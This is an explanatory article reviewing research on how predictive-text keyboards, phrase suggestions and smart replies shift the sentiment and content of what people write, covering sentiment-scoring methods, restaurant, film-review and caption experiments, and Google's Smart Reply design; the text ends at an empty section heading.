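# AI writing suggestions that shift the sentiment and opinions of what people write

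## Writing suggestions and how feeling and opinion in text are measured

A writing suggestion is any word, phrase, sentence or full reply that software offers a person while they write. Phone keyboards, email programs, word processors and chatbots produce them. In *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022) watched fourteen amateur writers in India write film reviews with suggestions switched on. One writer meant to call a film "warm and funny", but after typing "funny" noticed "heartwarming" in the suggested text. The writer accepted it and deleted "warm and", leaving "funny and heartwarming".

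That edit matters little, because the writer had given the film 9 out of 10 beforehand and either phrase fits that score. Another writer in the study had given a film 5 out of 10. The researchers had trained the software on hostile reviews, and it kept suggesting complaints. The review began mildly favourable and became negative about halfway through. The writer said afterwards that the suggestions had been convincing and that the review would have been more positive without them.

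Writing suggestions that lean one way could change the text, the writer's views, or the writer's life, and one can change without the others. A review can become more negative while its author likes the film as much as before, and a million posts can become more positive without anyone who wrote them having had a better day.

### How a suggestion reaches the screen

Most of these tools use a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to possible next words and can generate text from them. The model ranks what might follow the words typed so far, and the interface shows the top few candidates. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), built a phone keyboard that works this way. Their model, trained on restaurant reviews, picks the three most likely next words and extends each into a likely phrase, using a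 search that keeps several candidate continuations and drops the improbable ones as it goes. After "The", such a keyboard might offer "best", "worst" or "food", which are all grammatical but lead to different sentences.

The film-review software used a newer model, GPT-2, but worked in much the same way. It took in the last 50 words, waited for a 300-millisecond pause, and added words to its suggestion until their probability fell below a threshold. Each press of the tab key accepted one word.

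Ranking suggestions by probability can produce a bias that nobody intended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of a thousand reviewers who wrote "The staff were", 30 continued with "friendly", 25 with "helpful", 20 with "great" and 15 with "rude". A keyboard that suggests the three most likely words would always show the three compliments and never "rude", even though "rude" appeared half as often as "friendly" in the training text.

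Experimenters deliberately skew suggestions to favour one sentiment or one side of a question more often than the alternatives. The skew is generally only partial, because a complaint suggested in the middle of a glowing sentence would look like a malfunction. When Bhat and colleagues ran phrases from their two film-review models through a separate sentiment classifier, it labelled 76% of the positive model's phrases positive and 78% of the negative model's phrases negative.

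The tools differ in how much text they suggest at once and in how the writer accepts or refuses it. A phone keyboard suggests the next word or phrase in a row above the keys, and the writer refuses by continuing to type. A smart reply is a short, complete answer to a received message, offered as a button. In some chat programs, tapping the button sends the reply immediately. In Google's email, which made the design familiar, tapping it puts the reply into a draft that the user can edit or send. Either way, the user may write nothing themselves. Autocomplete shows a suggested continuation in the line being written, and the writer accepts it with a key or tap. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes suggestions at the cursor, in email clients and word processors, as the most common way AI suggestions enter writing today.

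A writer gives a chatbot a draft to revise, or just an instruction, and gets back a whole text. The writer then has to remove any wording they don't want, whereas a keyboard adds its suggested words only when the writer accepts them.

Researchers often classify AI writing suggestions as "AI-mediated communication". Rose-Hulman's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2024) reproduces the definition by Jeffrey Hancock, Mor Naaman and Karen Levy, in which a computational agent acts for a communicator by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". The term covers both spelling correction and ghostwriting, so it is too broad to be much use for predictions about any single tool.

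Seeing a suggestion (exposure) is also different from putting it into one's text (acceptance). A log of accepted words misses any influence from suggestions that writers see but reject. For example, the software offered one of the film reviewers the phrase "but the writing is also pretty good". The reviewer disagreed and rejected it, but took up its topic and wrote that "the writing of the film was weird".

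### How many people write this way

According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of people in the United States who never use AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% about a year later, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. Chavda's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in 10% of 10,000 randomly sampled webpages collected in July 2026.

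Writing accounted for 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in data running to mid-2025, according to a research summary from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. About two thirds of those writing messages were requests to edit, critique or summarise existing text.

These figures probably understate exposure to writing suggestions in the wider sense. Someone who tells a pollster that they never use AI to write may still tap suggested words on a phone keyboard every day without thinking of them as AI. A webpage may also show no sign that its author accepted a dozen suggested phrases.

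### Scoring the sentiment of a text

Sentiment is how positive or negative a text is. Human raters can judge it, or a program can compute it. For example, Arnold and colleagues showed pairs of short texts to three online workers, asked which text was more positive, allowed "neither" as an answer, and took the majority vote.

Other researchers ask people to rate sentiment on a numeric scale. For *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) tested raters' reading comprehension and trained them on known examples, then had 20 people score each of about 4,000 tweets from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). Individual raters' scores correlated at 0.888 with the group average, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so people mostly agree about a tweet's tone. For single words, Hutto and Gilbert asked workers to pick the score that "most other people" would choose, because this wording made the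 scores vary less. Raters cannot see what the writer felt, so these scores record only how people usually read the language.

Raters are slow and cost money, so researchers use word lists to score large volumes of text. LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, pronounced "Luke") sorts words into categories and counts how many words in a text fall into each. The version that Hutto and Gilbert examined lists 406 words under positive emotion and 499 under negative emotion. "The food here is exceptional" and "The food here is okay" get the same score because each contains one positive word, even though "exceptional" is stronger praise. The NRC lexicon, from Canada's National Research Council, records which words people associate with positive or negative sentiment and with particular emotions such as joy or anger. Mohammad's *Sentiment And Emotion Lexicons* describes the family of lists it belongs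 to, for which experts or crowd workers supplied the associations.

Word-happiness lists score each word instead of sorting it into a category. An early one, ANEW (Affective Norms for English Words), gives 1,034 words an average score from 1 (unhappy) to 9 (happy). *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (Dodds, Harris and colleagues, 2011) describes labMT, ANEW's successor for work on social media. It merges the 5,000 most frequent words from each of Twitter, Google Books, song lyrics and the *New York Times* into a list of 10,222 words, and 50 online workers rated how each one made them feel. "Laughter" averages 8.50, "food" 7.44, "truck" 5.48, "the" 4.98, "greed" 3.06 and "terrorist" 1.30. The two lists agree closely on the words they share (rank correlation 0.944), although students at the University of Florida rated the words in ANEW and online workers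 rated those in labMT.

Dodds and Danforth (2009), in *Measuring the happiness of large-scale written expression*, score the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as an example. Only three of its nine words are on the ANEW list: "quick" (6.64), "lazy" (4.38) and "dog" (7.57). Their average gives the sentence a score of 6.20, above the neutral 5. "Dog" accounts for most of that difference, since the sentence would score 5.51 without it.

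Dodds and Danforth caution that the method ignores what words mean in combination, so it suits only large bodies of text, and 6.20 should not be taken as a finding about the sentence. Reagan's *Towards a Science of Human Stories* (2017) reports that a range of word lists had an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect) of only 0.50 on single tweets, but were generally robust on longer texts. Ignoring context also causes errors. For example, "miss" counts as a sad word, which can lower the score of a newspaper's society pages, where it is often a title.

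VADER, the scorer that gives Hutto and Gilbert's paper its title, tries to repair some of this for short texts. It has its own list of just over 7,500 entries, slang and emoticons included, on a scale from −4 to +4: "okay" is 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. Five rules then adjust the scores:

- Exclamation marks strengthen a sentiment.
- A sentiment word in capitals counts for more than the same word in lower case.
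- Degree words such as "extremely" or "marginally" push the score up or down.
- "But" halves the weight of what comes before it and adds half again to what comes after.
- A negation in the three words before a sentiment word flips it.

For the sentence "The food here is great, but the service is horrible," simple addition gives 3.1 − 2.5 = 0.6, which is mildly positive. The "but" rule gives 1.55 − 3.75 = −2.20, which is much closer to how a person would read it. On the set of tweets described above, VADER's scores correlated with the group average at 0.881, about as well as a single human rater's did.

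Using the same list, a suggestion can raise the score by changing one word, even when the thing described is the same. If a keyboard changes "The food here is okay" to "The food here is great", the word score rises by 2.2 points.

### From word scores to a happiness index

A text-based happiness index is a number meant to track a population's happiness, computed from the sentiment of what its members write. The version that Dodds and colleagues ran on Twitter is the hand calculation above, scaled up:

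h(T) = Σ h(wᵢ) · fᵢ / Σ fᵢ

Here T is a body of text, such as all the posts from one day. The sum runs over every word wᵢ on the list, where h(wᵢ) is the word's average happiness rating and fᵢ is the number of times it appears in T. The result is an average of the word scores, weighted by how often each word appears.

In practice, analysts first remove words with near-neutral scores, often everything between 4 and 6, because words like "the" and "of" are so common that they pull every text's average towards 5. Removing them can change the average considerably. For example, "the food" averages 6.21 with "the" and 7.44 without it. Comparisons between texts scored in the same way are therefore more reliable than any single score, and Dodds and Danforth also express confidence in relative scores but not in absolute ones.

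Because the formula is a weighted average, an analyst can also trace any change in the index to particular words. Dodds and Danforth did this for song lyrics, whose average fell from about 6.4 before 1980 to 6.1 afterwards. Songwriters used "love", "baby" and "home" less, and "hate", "pain" and "death" more.

The Twitter index covered 46 billion words in nearly 4.6 billion posts by over 63 million users, from September 2008 to September 2011. The formula did not account for who or what chose the words, which hardly mattered in 2011. Hutto and Gilbert cite similar work from 2010, in which Adam Kramer used LIWC to estimate national happiness from Facebook status updates.

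Ordinary language is already positive, so ordinary text tends to score above neutral on an index of this kind. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) collected about five million ratings of frequent words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Russian. The sources included books, news, subtitles and tweets. In all 24, the median word scored above the neutral score of 5. In *Positivity of the English language*, Kloumann, Danforth and colleagues (2012) had found that, among the 5,000 most common words in each of four English sources, the share scoring above neutral was 72% on Twitter, 78% in the *New York Times*, 79% in Google Books and 64% in song lyrics. Rare words leaned positive about as much as common ones.

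This is a fact about vocabulary, and plenty of texts can still be negative. But because of it, a score above 5 doesn't show that the writer is happy. It also suggests that a language model trained on ordinary text will offer more pleasant words than unpleasant ones even if nobody skews it. To find out what suggestions add, a researcher has to compare assisted writing with other writing rather than with the midpoint of the scale.

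### Opinion, attitude and wellbeing

Sentiment scores are a poor guide to opinion, because a cheerful text can argue against a policy. Expressed opinion is the position a text argues for, whatever its writer believes. Typically, raters who do not know which software the writer used label the text, or each sentence of it, as supporting a proposition, opposing it or doing neither. A program can replace the raters once its labels match theirs closely enough.

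Reported attitude is the position a person gives in a survey, apart from the text they wrote. Researchers usually measure it with a question answered on a graded scale, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Asking both before and after the writing shows how far each person moved, but people may guess the study's purpose from the first question or try to stay consistent with their first answer. Asking only afterwards avoids these problems, but researchers must then rely on a comparison between groups.

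In the film study, reviewers gave their 1-to-10 ratings before they wrote. This let the researchers calculate the gap between each writer's own view and the software's slant. The reviewer whose text became negative had given a rating of 5, and the hostile reviews used to train the software averaged 2.5, so the gap was 2.5 points. The earlier rating could not show whether that reviewer's opinion of the film had changed by the end, and the evidence on that is the reviewer's own account.

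Some researchers measure wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes or feels to them, by prompting people during the day to say how they feel. Others have people reconstruct the previous day. Dodds and Danforth turned to text because such methods are intrusive, rely on memory and are kept small by their cost. Text indexes also aim to measure something narrower than wellbeing as a whole. Dodds and colleagues distinguish momentary happiness from a person's considered judgement of their life, and tune their Twitter measure to momentary happiness. How well any such index tracks either one is disputed.

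### Reading an experiment

To test whether suggestions change what people write, experimenters randomly assign participants to different versions of the software. This makes the groups similar on average in mood, skill and prior opinion, so a difference between their texts that is larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the software. A control group writes without suggestions, or with unslanted ones, to provide a baseline. Without that baseline, comparing a positive group with a negative group can show that the slant matters, but not which group moved away from what people would have written anyway.

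The film study randomly assigned writers to the favourable or the hostile model, but everyone wrote the unassisted review first and the assisted one second, about a different film. The assisted reviews had shorter, plainer sentences, such as "The acting was flat and the writing was terrible." The suggestions followed the same pattern and are the likely cause, though tiredness or the second film may have contributed. The study is a good source on how suggestions influence a writer, but it had only fourteen participants, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

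Many experiments report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores around their average. If assisted writers average 6.0 on some scale, unassisted writers average 5.6, and the standard deviation is 2, then d is 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. When scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the assisted group would score above the unassisted average at a d of 0.2, and about 69% at a d of 0.5, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

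## Restaurant reviews written with positive or negative phrase suggestions

In their 2018 paper on restaurant reviews, Arnold and colleagues first checked whether the phrases suggested by an ordinary predictive keyboard already tend to be positive. They then deliberately skewed the suggestions and had 38 people write reviews with the keyboard.

### Why ordinary suggestions lean positive

A keyboard that suggests phrases to review writers needs many existing reviews as training data, and people mostly post favourable ones. On a scale of one to five stars, the average was 3.59 for about 197,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, 3.93 for 1.6 million TripAdvisor reviews and 4.16 for 82 million Amazon product reviews. At least half of the Amazon reviews gave five stars. Because such collections contain far more praise than complaint, a model trained on them will tend to rank praise higher.

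To try to remove the sentiment bias from the suggestions, the researchers randomly cut Yelp reviews until every star rating had the same number, then trained their model on the rest. To test whether the bias remained, they took reviews the model had never seen and simulated retyping each one up to a chosen word. They then picked one of the three phrases the keyboard would have shown at that point. Online workers judged which was more positive, that phrase or the next five words of the original review.

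The suggestions still leaned positive. At the start of a sentence, the workers judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 cases (62%), and the other 99 include ties. The lean was weaker in the middle of a sentence, where they judged the suggestion more positive in 112 comparisons and less positive in 72, with about 50 ties.

The star rating of the original review also mattered more at the start of a sentence. Each extra star there shifted the odds towards the reviewer's own words by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.2 mid-sentence. This would be expected if the model started sentences with similar pleasant phrases regardless of the review, but followed the writer's tone mid-sentence.

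Arnold and colleagues were not sure why a balanced collection of reviews still produced positive suggestions. Length cannot explain it, because one-star reviews averaged 146.6 words and five-star reviews 115.4, so the collection contained more one-star text. They point out that even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as "a friend recommended this to me", and that some reviewers mention the good points before they complain. Ranking suggestions by probability favours common wording, which may add to the problem if diners praise in stock phrases but complain about particulars, such as cold soup or a forty-minute wait, though the researchers did not test this.

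They repeated the comparison with single words instead of phrases, using another 500 pairs, and found no clear difference in tone. At the start of a sentence, the workers mostly answered that neither word was more positive, and in mid-sentence their votes split evenly among the three answers. A single word is often "the" or "was", which has no tone to judge, so the slant of a suggestion lies mainly in how the phrase continues.

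Writers also accept more of the suggested text when they see phrases instead of single words. *Impacts of Predictive Text on Writing Content* (Arnold, 2020), a doctoral dissertation, describes an experiment in which twenty students wrote restaurant reviews on two versions of a keyboard. Both versions generated the same phrases, but one showed only the first word of each. Arnold excluded reviews that consisted almost entirely of suggestions. In the rest, students took 45% of their words from suggestions when they saw phrases, compared with 28% when they saw single words. They didn't type any faster with phrases, because they spent the time saved on tapping reading the suggestions.

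### How the researchers skewed the phrases

For the main experiment, Arnold and colleagues needed two keyboards that differed in sentiment and in as little else as possible. Training one model on five-star reviews and another on one-star reviews made the suggestions too irrelevant, and newer methods for steering a model's tone ran too slowly for live typing. They settled on reranking, which means generating many phrases and then choosing among them:

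1. The balanced model lists the 20 likeliest next words and extends each into its 20 likeliest phrases, which gives 400 candidates.
2. A classifier, trained to predict a review's star rating from pairs of adjacent words, estimates the probability that each candidate came from a five-star review (for the positive keyboard) or a one-star review (for the negative keyboard).
3. The program starts with the three likeliest phrases that begin with different words.
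4. It repeatedly swaps these for candidates that the classifier rates as more positive, or more negative. The three first words must stay different, and each new phrase must be at least 0.36 times as likely as the phrase it replaces.

To illustrate the last condition with invented numbers, suppose the model gives "was friendly" a probability of 1 in 100 after "the staff". The positive keyboard can replace it with "was super friendly", which is half as likely (1 in 200), but not with "is an absolute treasure", which is a tenth as likely (1 in 1,000), no matter how positive the classifier rates it.

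A higher limit makes the suggestions more plausible but less slanted. Without a limit, the program could pick the most extreme of the 400 candidates, but those were sometimes ungrammatical, awkward or off topic, and people in pilot tests tended to ignore suggestions that seemed irrelevant. A limit of 1 would leave little skew, because the program could swap in a more positive phrase only if it was at least as likely as the one it replaced. Arnold and colleagues chose 0.36 because the phrases it allowed were mostly grammatical and still skewed. The limit applies to each swap separately, so two swaps in a row could leave a phrase about 0.13 times as likely as the original.

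With this design, the skew depends on what the writer has already typed. The skew can be strongest at the start of a sentence, where more complaints are likely enough to be suggested. The method also needs no new language model, so a system built to maximise sentiment could use it with very little change.

The researchers then checked the result with Google's sentiment-analysis service, which scores text from −1 to +1. Over 500 points in existing reviews, the positive keyboard's phrases averaged 0.23 and the negative keyboard's 0.07, so even the negative keyboard was mildly positive on average. The positive keyboard did not differ significantly from the balanced, unskewed model. The labels are therefore a little misleading, since the "positive" keyboard was close to an ordinary one and the "negative" keyboard offered less praise than an ordinary one would.

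### What 38 people wrote

The 38 participants came from a university's participant pool and worked on their own phones for about an hour. Before writing, each named four places to review, two where their experience had been better than average and two where it had been worse, and gave each place a star rating. As they wrote the four reviews, the software switched keyboards after each one, so that each person used both keyboards for good experiences and for bad ones. This produced 152 reviews and let the researchers compare the same person's writing on the two keyboards.

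Arnold and colleagues described the phrases to participants as "shortcuts", because "suggestions" might have sounded like a hint about what to write. The keyboard also flashed a suggested word when the writer began to type it, which drew attention to how the suggestion could save effort.

Three online raters scored every sentence of each review on two separate scales from 0 to 2, one for positive content and one for negative content. A sentence such as "the service was atrocious but the food made up for it" could score above 0 on both. The raters agreed well, with values of 0.84 and 0.85 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

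Reviews averaged 1.22 for positive content when written with the positive keyboard and 0.98 with the negative keyboard. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the keyboards had no effect (p = .0007, d ≈ 0.37).

People who gave a restaurant more stars also wrote more positively about it. Switching from the negative to the positive keyboard had 77% of the effect of one extra star on how positive the review was.

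Negative content did not differ detectably between the keyboards. The amount of praise changed while the amount of complaint stayed about the same.

The writers also rated each restaurant again after reviewing it. Their ratings rose by an average of 0.27 stars with the positive keyboard and 0.10 with the negative one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment gives no good evidence that the keyboards changed anyone's reported attitude to a restaurant. It isn't strong evidence against a change either, since a study of 38 people could easily miss a difference of a sixth of a star.

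A few participants wrote almost entirely by tapping suggestions, perhaps to finish quickly. Excluding them did not change the overall results, so they do not account for the difference.

An error kept the planned questionnaire about the keyboards from appearing, so one of the researchers scored the free comments people left after each review, without knowing which keyboard each comment was about. The 33 people who commented every time were more favourable about the positive keyboard (p = .0008). Unfavourable comments showed no reliable difference between keyboards. One participant wrote, "At times I felt like the predictions were guiding my writing."

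Arnold and colleagues found this preference particularly concerning because it suggests that people may like the tool that skews their writing. But participants may have preferred that tool because its suggestions were more relevant. In the dissertation, Arnold observes that writers saw only the positive slant as relevant, and that the training data already slanted positive. Some participants had also listed no restaurant below four stars, even though the instructions asked for two bad experiences. A keyboard that offered less praise would often have conflicted with what those people wanted to write.

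### What the comparison can support

Arnold and colleagues infer that positive suggestions intensify praise, turning what would have been a mildly positive sentence into a clearly positive one. The experiment can't establish this because every participant wrote with suggestions. If unassisted reviews would have averaged 1.22, for example, the positive suggestions had no effect and the negative ones reduced praise.

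The first study makes it more likely that the suggestions made reviews somewhat more positive. The balanced model's phrases were more positive than what reviewers had written on their own, and the positive keyboard was about as positive as the balanced model. But this compares suggestions with text, and writers can refuse suggestions. The random assignment supports a narrower claim, that changing the slant of the suggestions changed the text.

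The finding on negative content is harder to use because the negative keyboard still suggested more praise than complaints, so the experiment provides little evidence about a keyboard that mostly suggests complaints.

The sample was also small. Working back from the reported test statistic gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.4 points for the difference in positive content. That would correspond to anywhere from about a third of a star to more than a whole star.

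Participants may also have guessed the study's purpose. The researchers asked them for good and bad experiences, and after every review asked how the sentiment of the shortcuts compared with the experience. From the second review onwards, participants had reason to think that sentiment mattered, and comments at the end suggest that at least one person had worked out the purpose. Arnold and colleagues consider the wish to please the experimenter the strongest threat to applying their result outside the laboratory. Some people may have used the phrases more than usual because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

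*When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a later experiment on gender stereotypes in phone-keyboard suggestions, addresses some of these problems. One group writes without suggestions, which provides the missing baseline. The others get suggestions whose slant varies from story to story, because a constant slant might reveal the experiment's purpose.

### Film reviews with a model that really is negative

Two studies of film reviews provide some of the missing evidence on negative suggestions. By 2021, researchers could train GPT-2 on negative reviews alone and still get fluent, relevant phrases. *How do people interact with biased text prediction models while writing?* (Bhat, Agashe and Joshi, 2021) describes a pilot study in which six people each reviewed two films, one with suggestions and one without. A sentiment classifier gave the positive model's text an average score of 2.3 and the negative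 model's −1.6, so the negative model's text was negative on average, not just less positive.

In the pilot, independent readers saw only the reviews and guessed what rating each writer had given the film. The restaurant study did not include this check.

| Slant of suggestions | Writer's rating | Readers' guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7 | 7.7 | +0.7 |
| Positive | 3 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
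| Positive | 2 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Negative | 6 | 6.7 | +0.7 |
| Negative | 6 | 5.3 | −0.7 |
| Neutral | 10 | 9.3 | −0.7 |

The readers came within a point every time, and their errors did not lean in the direction of the suggestions. Six writers are too few to rule out an effect like the one in the restaurant study, but these readers could still tell the writer's verdict from a review written with slanted suggestions.

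Most of the six writers noticed the slant. One said, "When I write something negative, the suggestions try to cover it up." The writers tended to accept a phrase if it was "more or less" what they had in mind, and several later deleted much of what they had accepted. One writer with a negative view complained that the negative suggestions made the review more extreme than intended.

Bhat and colleagues then studied fourteen people to see how the effect depends on the distance between the writer's opinion and the software's slant. When the two were close, writers mostly didn't notice the slant. One writer, who had given a film 1 out of 10 and was using a model that suggested negative phrases, described the experience as a conversation in which both were "hating on the movie together".

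The clearest shifts came when the writer agreed with the software's general direction or held a middling view. One reviewer, who had given a film 8 and was using the favourable model, began by complaining about the slow pace. The suggestions then made the reviewer think "I'm being too much of a downer", and the rest of the review was full of praise. The reviewer described in the previous section, whose verdict soured halfway through, is another example. Others in the same position resisted the suggestions. A writer who had given a film 4 kept being offered harsher complaints than they wanted to make, and toned down "the movie is just boring" to "the movie did get boring to watch".

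When the suggestions were far from the writers' own opinions, they mostly annoyed people without changing their verdicts. One writer who hated a film accepted most of "made it all the more interesting" but changed the last word to "tiresome". The suggestions backfired with another writer, whose rating was 5. This writer began by calling the film "okay-ish", grew irritated at the favourable model's repeated praise, and ended up writing "this movie is not good".

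This fits the idea that suggestions turn mild praise into clear praise, but it also indicates that writers with firm opposing views are hard to sway. The evidence comes from only a few people at each distance. If the pattern holds more widely, many reviewers would be susceptible to a keyboard that makes mildly positive suggestions, since their ratings average between 3.6 and 4.2 stars.

Bhat and colleagues also raise the question of whether suggestions change what people choose to say or only how they word it, which the restaurant study leaves open. In their own study, writers often replaced their own phrasing with the software's, but the researchers never saw anyone abandon an idea they already had in mind. Writers took ideas from the suggestions when they had none ready. Sentence-by-sentence sentiment scores cannot distinguish a change in wording from a change in content, because "the food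 was great" counts as more positive whether it replaces "the food was good" or a comment about the parking.

The fourteen-person study had no neutral version of the software. In pilot tests, a model trained on reviews of every rating tended to adapt to the writer's sentiment as the review went on. A keyboard with no deliberate skew may therefore reinforce whatever tone the writer starts with.

### Image captions and the missing baseline

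Two years after the restaurant study, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos ran an experiment that did include writing without suggestions (*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, 2020). They recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and asked each to write captions for twelve photographs on a phone keyboard. For four photographs the keyboard always showed three suggested words, for four it showed none, and for the other four it showed them only when the model's confidence was high. The analysis covers 109 people and 1,308 captions.

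The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have listed it among its top three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They could check this afterwards for any caption, including those written without suggestions on the screen, which let them measure all the captions the same way.

| Average per caption | No suggestions | Always shown | Shown when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
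| Total words | 14.6 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Unpredictable words | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Share of words that were predictable | 55% | 61% | 57% |

When suggestions were always shown, people used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). Their captions were also shorter, which is odd if they only wanted to save effort. Typing a word takes more work without suggestions, so people trying to save effort should have written the shortest captions when they had no suggestions.

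To explain this, the researchers propose that a suggestion can make a writer skip a word. Someone typing "a tennis player is swinging his racket on a green tennis court" might be about to type "green" when the keyboard suggests "tennis". Tapping it still produces a good caption, but without the colour. In the 436 captions written without suggestions, the researchers found 488 places where the keyboard would have suggested the word after next. "Red" and "white" were among the words most often at risk of being skipped. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also found fewer adjectives, especially colour words, in captions written with suggestions always visible.

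Other writers may instead have written "man" where they would otherwise have written "hitter" or "baseball player". Either way, the caption is still true but less detailed.

The caption study shows that single-word suggestions can change content even when nobody has skewed them, although single words showed no clear sentiment lean in the earlier comparison. It does not provide the baseline missing from the restaurant study, because the researchers did not measure sentiment and most of the photographs showed ordinary scenes such as surfers, kites and trains. The model was also trained on similar captions, so its suggestions were more apt than a general-purpose keyboard's. When people ignored the suggestions during practice, as 48 did, the software encouraged them to practise again.

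As in the restaurant study, people liked the suggestions. When asked which keyboard was best for accuracy, for specificity and for speed, they chose the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one that never did 20 times. The preference is understandable, because suggestions reduced typing errors and sped up slower typists.

### Choosing suggestions by how often people accept them

All the keyboards described so far start from a prediction of what the writer will type. A company could instead pick the suggestions that people are most likely to accept. Arnold, Chang and Kalai (2017), in *Counterfactual Language Model Adaptation for Suggesting Phrases*, explain the difference with the opening of a restaurant review. "I love this place" is a reasonable prediction, but a writer who hadn't thought of the much rarer "This was truly a wonderful experience" might prefer that suggestion.

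Testing every possible keyboard on real writers would take too long, so they developed a way to estimate how a new one would perform from the records of an old one. For each suggestion, the old keyboard logs the words typed so far, the phrase it offered, the probability with which it chose that phrase, and how many words the writer accepted. The estimated reward of a new keyboard is then

R = (1/n) Σ δᵢ · min(M, hᵢ / pᵢ)

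where n is the number of logged suggestions, δᵢ is the number of words the writer accepted from suggestion i, pᵢ is the old keyboard's probability of offering it, and hᵢ is the new keyboard's. Suppose the old keyboard offered a phrase with probability 0.02 and the writer took three words of it. A new keyboard that would offer the same phrase with probability 0.06 gets credit for nine words, because it would make that successful offer three times as often. The cap M, which the researchers set at 10 when fitting the model, stops one lucky acceptance of a very rare phrase from dominating the total.

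In the study, 74 online workers used the keyboard to review the restaurant chain Chipotle. The keyboard made 29,958 suggestions, and the writers accepted at least one word from only 7% of them. Yet accepted suggestions supplied 3,745 of the 5,125 words in the finished reviews, or 73%. The keyboard renews its suggestions after every tap, so a writer can refuse most of them and still take most of the text from the keyboard. A low acceptance rate is therefore poor evidence that a tool has little influence.

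The researchers then adjusted their model to maximise the estimated reward. The adjusted model favoured long words and pronouns and avoided punctuation. It had a higher estimated reward than the original on records held back for testing, but the improvement is only an estimate because nobody wrote with the adjusted keyboard.

Sentiment was not one of the features the model could adjust. But people in the restaurant experiment spoke more favorably of the positive keyboard. If they also accept positive phrases more readily, a company that tunes its suggestions for acceptance would make them more positive without intending to. The same method would help a company that wanted to shift sentiment deliberately. Arnold presents it as a way to change what people write while keeping the suggestions acceptable to them, and asks platforms to disclose any such attempt.

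Arnold and colleagues describe what they call a chain of bias, in which skewed training data leads to skewed suggestions, which lead to skewed text. The phrase comparison supports the first link, because the suggestions stayed skewed after an attempt to balance the data. The experiment with 38 people supports the second. In 2020 Arnold and colleagues added that text written with suggestions will become training data for later systems, so even a small bias in word choice could grow over time. Their experiment did not test this prediction.

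Arnold's dissertation also proposes a simple safeguard, which is to let people turn off next-word suggestions but still get completions after typing a word's first letter. By then the writer probably has a word in mind, and this adds at most one tap per word. When Arnold was writing in 2020, neither Google's nor Apple's phone keyboard offered that setting.

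## Smart replies in live chat conversations

A smart reply supplies a whole message rather than the few words a keyboard suggests, and the recipient may answer in the same tone. Google launched Smart Reply in its Inbox email app in November 2015. The next year it helped write 10% of the replies that Inbox users sent from phones, as Kannan, Kurach and colleagues reported in *Smart Reply* (2016). By 2017 the share was about 12%, according to Strope and Kurzweil's *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (2017).

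### How Google chose three replies

A neural network first estimates how likely the user is to answer an email from a phone, and the software shows no suggested replies if the estimate is too low. It is meant to show none for newsletters, open-ended questions or sensitive subjects. In 2016, about 11% of incoming messages passed this test.

A second network, trained on emails and the replies people sent to them, scores replies by how likely they are to follow a given email. It can choose only from a fixed list, which the developers drew from the sentences users sent most often. Some common sentences are unsuitable as suggestions, and Kannan and colleagues give "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" as examples. To build a cleaner list, the developers started with about 100 intents, such as thanking or declining, and a few sample replies for each. An algorithm extended these labels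 to similar sentences, and human raters checked that each reply was labeled correctly. The list leaves out both hostile and intimate replies, so most of what remains is polite and a little bland.

Google's early prototype for suggesting email replies offered "I love you" in response to almost anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the network was trained to find likely replies. People very often answer emails with "Thanks", "Sounds good" or "I love you", so these scored well whenever the email gave the network little information for choosing a more specific reply.

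The developers fixed this by adjusting for how common each reply is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I love you" makes up 2% of all replies and also has a 2% chance of following a request for a sales report. "I'll send it today" makes up only 0.01% of replies but has a 1% chance of following that request. "I love you" ranks higher by probability alone. Dividing each reply's probability by its overall frequency gives "I love you" a score of 1 and "I'll send it today" a score of 100. The finished product used a milder correction, which Kannan and colleagues call "light".

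Even after the correction, the network still favored positive replies. For the email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten best-scoring replies were all ways of saying yes. The developers therefore added two rules. The first is that the software never shows two replies with the same intent. The second applies when at least one of the top two replies is clearly affirmative and none of the top three is negative. The software then searches again among negative replies only and replaces the third reply with one of them. For the meeting email, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." A matching rule adds a positive reply when all the leading candidates are negative. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept this arrangement.

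The rule guarantees a way to say no, but the suggestions still favor saying yes. Two of the three replies for the meeting are still acceptances, and the refusal comes last. Of the suggested replies people used, 45% were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third. The rule also does nothing when the leading candidates are thanks or compliments, because only replies that begin with words like "Yes" or "Sure" trigger it.

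### The developers' defence

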